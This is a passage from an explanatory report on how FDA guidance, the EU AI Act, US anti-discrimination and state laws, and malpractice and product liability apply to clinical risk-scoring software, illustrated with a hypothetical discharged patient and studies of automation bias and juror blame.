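For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which data the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. NEWS2 would easily meet this criterion because a nurse can recalculate the score. A machine-learned score might meet it if its developer explained it well.

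But the fourth criterion concerns whether the developer makes review possible, so the product does not become a device if a doctor never opens the explanation. In the 2023 *JAMA* experiment, biased models misled clinicians even when they were shown an explanation. Software could therefore meet the criterion and still get very little real review.

The FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. It cites automation bias, which it says can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them. The January 2026 guidance moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's approach is otherwise the same, and that the agency still hasn't defined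 "time-critical".

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Suggests assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment | Not a device, if it also meets the fourth criterion |
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
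| Detects sepsis from the patient's record and raises an alert | Device |
| Looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and pulse readings and alerts a clinician | Device |

The guidance is not binding, and software that fits its description of a device may never go through review. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation.

### Software that reassures

None of the FDA's examples recommends watching a patient less closely, so it is unclear how the criteria apply to a low-risk label like Joan Pritchard's. If the hospital discharged her on the label alone, the software would replace a clinician's judgement and fail the third criterion. If a doctor made the decision, the software might not be regulated, because the decision doesn't have to be made within minutes and the FDA doesn't generally treat a few routine vital signs as a pattern.

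Software that advises a doctor about discharge might still count as a device. A bare "safe to go home" could count as a specific directive, which also fails the third criterion, and a model that relied on frequent readings or trends might fail the first. But the same score could plausibly be a device when it pages the response team and not when it advises a doctor about discharge, even though staff are much less likely to notice a wrong discharge than a false alarm.

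### What authorised tools assume

In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 measurements to sort patients into four risk groups. It is for adults whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Staff are supposed to consider the score alongside other tests and their own assessment, and never rely on it alone. The FDA also cleared eCARTv5 that year, which is meant to give trained staff extra information during routine monitoring.

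Both authorisations assume that someone is already looking after the patient and will continue to. A hospital that used a low eCARTv5 score to cancel vital signs checks would be using it for a different purpose. The FDA might not stop the hospital, because it generally regulates what companies sell rather than how doctors practise. But the hospital couldn't cite the clearance as evidence that cancelling the checks was safe.

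### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would rate each function on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts: it may offer information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. The FDA would expect more evidence for software that rates higher on these scales. They resemble model influence and decision consequence in the agency's drug guidance.

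A program that reported Joan's risk to a doctor as 1.5% would rate low for independence, one that recommended sending her home would rate higher, and one that discharged her without anyone's approval would rate highest. Adding "use your clinical judgement" to the recommendation would probably not lower the program's rating, because the FDA would look at the substance of the advice.

The FDA also suggests testing whether software reassures people too readily and how soon it recognises an emergency. Software that sent everyone to the emergency department would also do badly on these tests. They come closer to addressing wrong low-risk labels than anything in the January guidance.

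The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, supports this because early studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. This may be reasonable for software that only adds alerts, but with software that reduces monitoring, patients would bear the extra risk while evidence was being collected. One of the proposed checks, a clinician's review of a sample of outputs, would find few misses if misses were rare.

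Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but asked the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Even if the ideas became policy, they would not cover most of the scores hospitals now use on wards, because those scores don't use generative AI.

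### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which will include most monitoring software that counts as a medical device under EU law. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

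- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but a developer might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen. Making doctors aware of the bias is a weak safeguard, because wrong recommendations misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, if a hospital gives a doctor forty labels to approve in one morning, the hospital is causing much of the bias.

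Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for sending a patient home.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act lists emergency triage as a stand-alone use, so some hospital software may have to comply by the earlier date.

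The rules could change again before then. The Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but the Council and the Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that a separate revision of the EU's device regulations could still make those regulations the main framework.

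### Discrimination, and the power to overrule

American hospitals that take federal money must also comply with a federal rule against discrimination, 45 CFR 92.210. It covers any tool that supports decisions about patient care, including a paper chart. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of the same regulations, concerning gender identity, but the provision on decision tools still appears to be in force.

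The rule could miss some of the problems that tests on past records have revealed. Fingertip oxygen readings overestimate the true level more often in Black patients, but they do not measure race, so a hospital could search its tools for race variables and never examine the score that uses these readings. The general ban on discrimination might still apply, but someone would first have to discover the difference in accuracy.

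State laws address when a professional must review AI more than what happens when that professional disagrees with it. A 2025 Texas law allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates. Since January 2025, only a licensed professional, not an algorithm, may decide for a California health insurer that care is not medically necessary. A 2024 Georgia bill, which did not pass, would have gone further by requiring a person with the authority to override AI to review health care decisions that relied on it. Pennsylvania legislators proposed in 2025 that a human make the final decision when hospitals and insurers use AI.

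Neither the Texas law nor the California law would have protected Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who feared discipline if she overrode a sepsis alert. To protect her, a law would have to forbid hospitals from punishing staff who override software in good faith.

ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes Senator Bill Cassidy's draft federal bill, which would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and ONC. The bill's comment period closed on 1 December. Separately, House lawmakers want to bar AI from denying insurance claims on grounds of medical necessity.

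### If Joan's doctor agreed with the label

Suppose Joan's hospital requires a doctor to approve each discharge. Her doctor sees the low-risk label and the normal readings and approves her discharge without visiting her. She dies at home on the second night. Her daughter could sue the doctor, the hospital and the software's developer.

Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so in 2024 Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford studied lawsuits over injuries involving any kind of software. They searched about 800 cases and found 51 relevant decisions. Families could bring ordinary malpractice claims against clinicians, but had difficulty applying product liability law, which developed around physical goods, to software.

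To hold the doctor liable, Joan's daughter would have to show that the doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor would have, and that this caused Joan's death. A matching recommendation from the software would not settle whether the doctor took enough care. The doctor could argue that sending home a patient with normal readings on the third day is ordinary practice. The daughter's lawyer would reply that a careful doctor would have asked Joan how she felt and who would be at home.

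Causation may be harder to prove, because in most states the daughter must show that Joan would probably have survived if she had stayed. Let *h* be the chance that a patient like Joan dies if she deteriorates at home, and *w* the chance if it happens on the ward. If the ward saves some patients and costs no additional lives, the share of those who die at home whom the ward would have saved is

(*h* − *w*)/*h*.

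This share is more than half only if *w* is less than half of *h*. If the risk of death is 40% at home and 25% on the ward, the share is 37.5%, so the daughter could lose even though the discharge raised her mother's risk by 60%. Some states would allow her to claim for the lost chance of survival. Joan was also not connected to any monitor when she deteriorated, so nobody could show when a ward nurse would have noticed.

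**The hospital.** If the hospital employs the doctor, it is normally liable for his negligence, and it is also liable for the nurse who didn't record Joan's remark. The daughter could claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or maintaining the software. The surveys of American hospitals suggest that many would struggle to show they had tested every model locally. It would also damage the hospital's defence if the committee had ignored an earlier audit that found misses among patients who live alone. This risk could tempt a hospital not to do audits, though a court might consider that careless too.

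A family that sues the software's developer for product liability usually has to identify a defect, and often has to show that a safer design was feasible. That is difficult when the defect lies somewhere in the weights of a machine-learned model. The developer could also argue that it warned doctors about the software's limits and that the doctor made the decision. The sales contract may require the hospital to cover the developer's legal costs, so Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate those terms before they buy.

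Courts have allowed some lawsuits against software developers to proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a family alleged that ordering software had changed a request for continuous oxygen monitoring after surgery to one for much less monitoring, and that the patient suffered brain damage as a result. A federal appeals court revived the case in 2022. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. That ruling may help families who sue over clinical software, though it came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts.

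FDA review can also affect the developer's liability. Full premarket approval, which the FDA requires for the riskiest devices, blocks many claims under state law, but clearance based on similarity to an existing device usually doesn't. eCARTv5 received this kind of clearance. The Sepsis ImmunoScore went through a third route, De Novo, for new kinds of device. In 2024 a federal court in Louisiana held that De Novo authorisation blocked claims over a Dexcom glucose monitor. If other courts agreed, a family might be able to sue over eCARTv5 but not the Sepsis ImmunoScore, for reasons unrelated to how often either is wrong.

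A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

In the United States, the doctor is probably the easiest of the three for Joan's daughter to sue, because malpractice law already covers what he did. That could make him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of an automated system he had little control over. But he had the authority to keep Joan in hospital and didn't use it.

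### Whom mock jurors blame

A reviewer may care more about what a jury would think of the decision than about legal doctrine. Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI advised a doctor on a treatment and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

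When the AI recommended standard care, study participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Accepting the software's advice seems safest when it matches what most doctors would do.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

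| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were only slightly less likely, if at all, to hold the radiologist liable when an AI had made the same mistake than when there was no AI. When the radiologist had contradicted an AI that turned out to be right, they were more likely to do so, by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. They were more lenient towards a radiologist who had contradicted the AI if they learned how often it raised false alarms.

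These results give a doctor a strong reason to agree with an alert. If software warns that Joan is in danger and her doctor sends her home anyway, the warning will be the first thing a jury hears about if she sues. The doctor may therefore keep Joan in a bed she doesn't need for fear of contradicting what is actually a false alarm.

The incentive is less clear when the software labels a patient low-risk. If a doctor accepts the label and the patient dies, the label offers slight legal protection at most, as with the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Rejecting the label keeps the patient in hospital, where a lawsuit is less likely. Fear of being sued might therefore make doctors more cautious than the label suggests, but they also face pressure to discharge patients because others are waiting for beds. If discharge is also standard care, Tobia's results suggest that agreeing with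 the software is the easier decision to defend.

Neither experiment concerned monitoring, and participants knew that the patient had been harmed. They also decided alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but when lawyers negotiate a settlement, both sides consider what a jury might decide.

### Did a physician really review it?

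Lawsuits against American health insurers have raised the question of what counts as a review. In Minnesota, patients and families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care, such as in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors thought necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

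The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so this figure is not the error rate for all denials. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, staff who were supposed to exercise judgement had very little room to do it.

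In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend less on the software's accuracy than on what the staff and physicians did.

A dispute over another insurer's software shows how brief a review can be. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Cigna's doctors, helped by a program that sorted payment requests, had rejected more than 300,000 in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the program sped up payment for routine procedures.

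Hospital record systems also log who opened which screen and when. If the hospital told Joan's daughter that a doctor had reviewed the discharge, her lawyer could request the log and check how long the review took.
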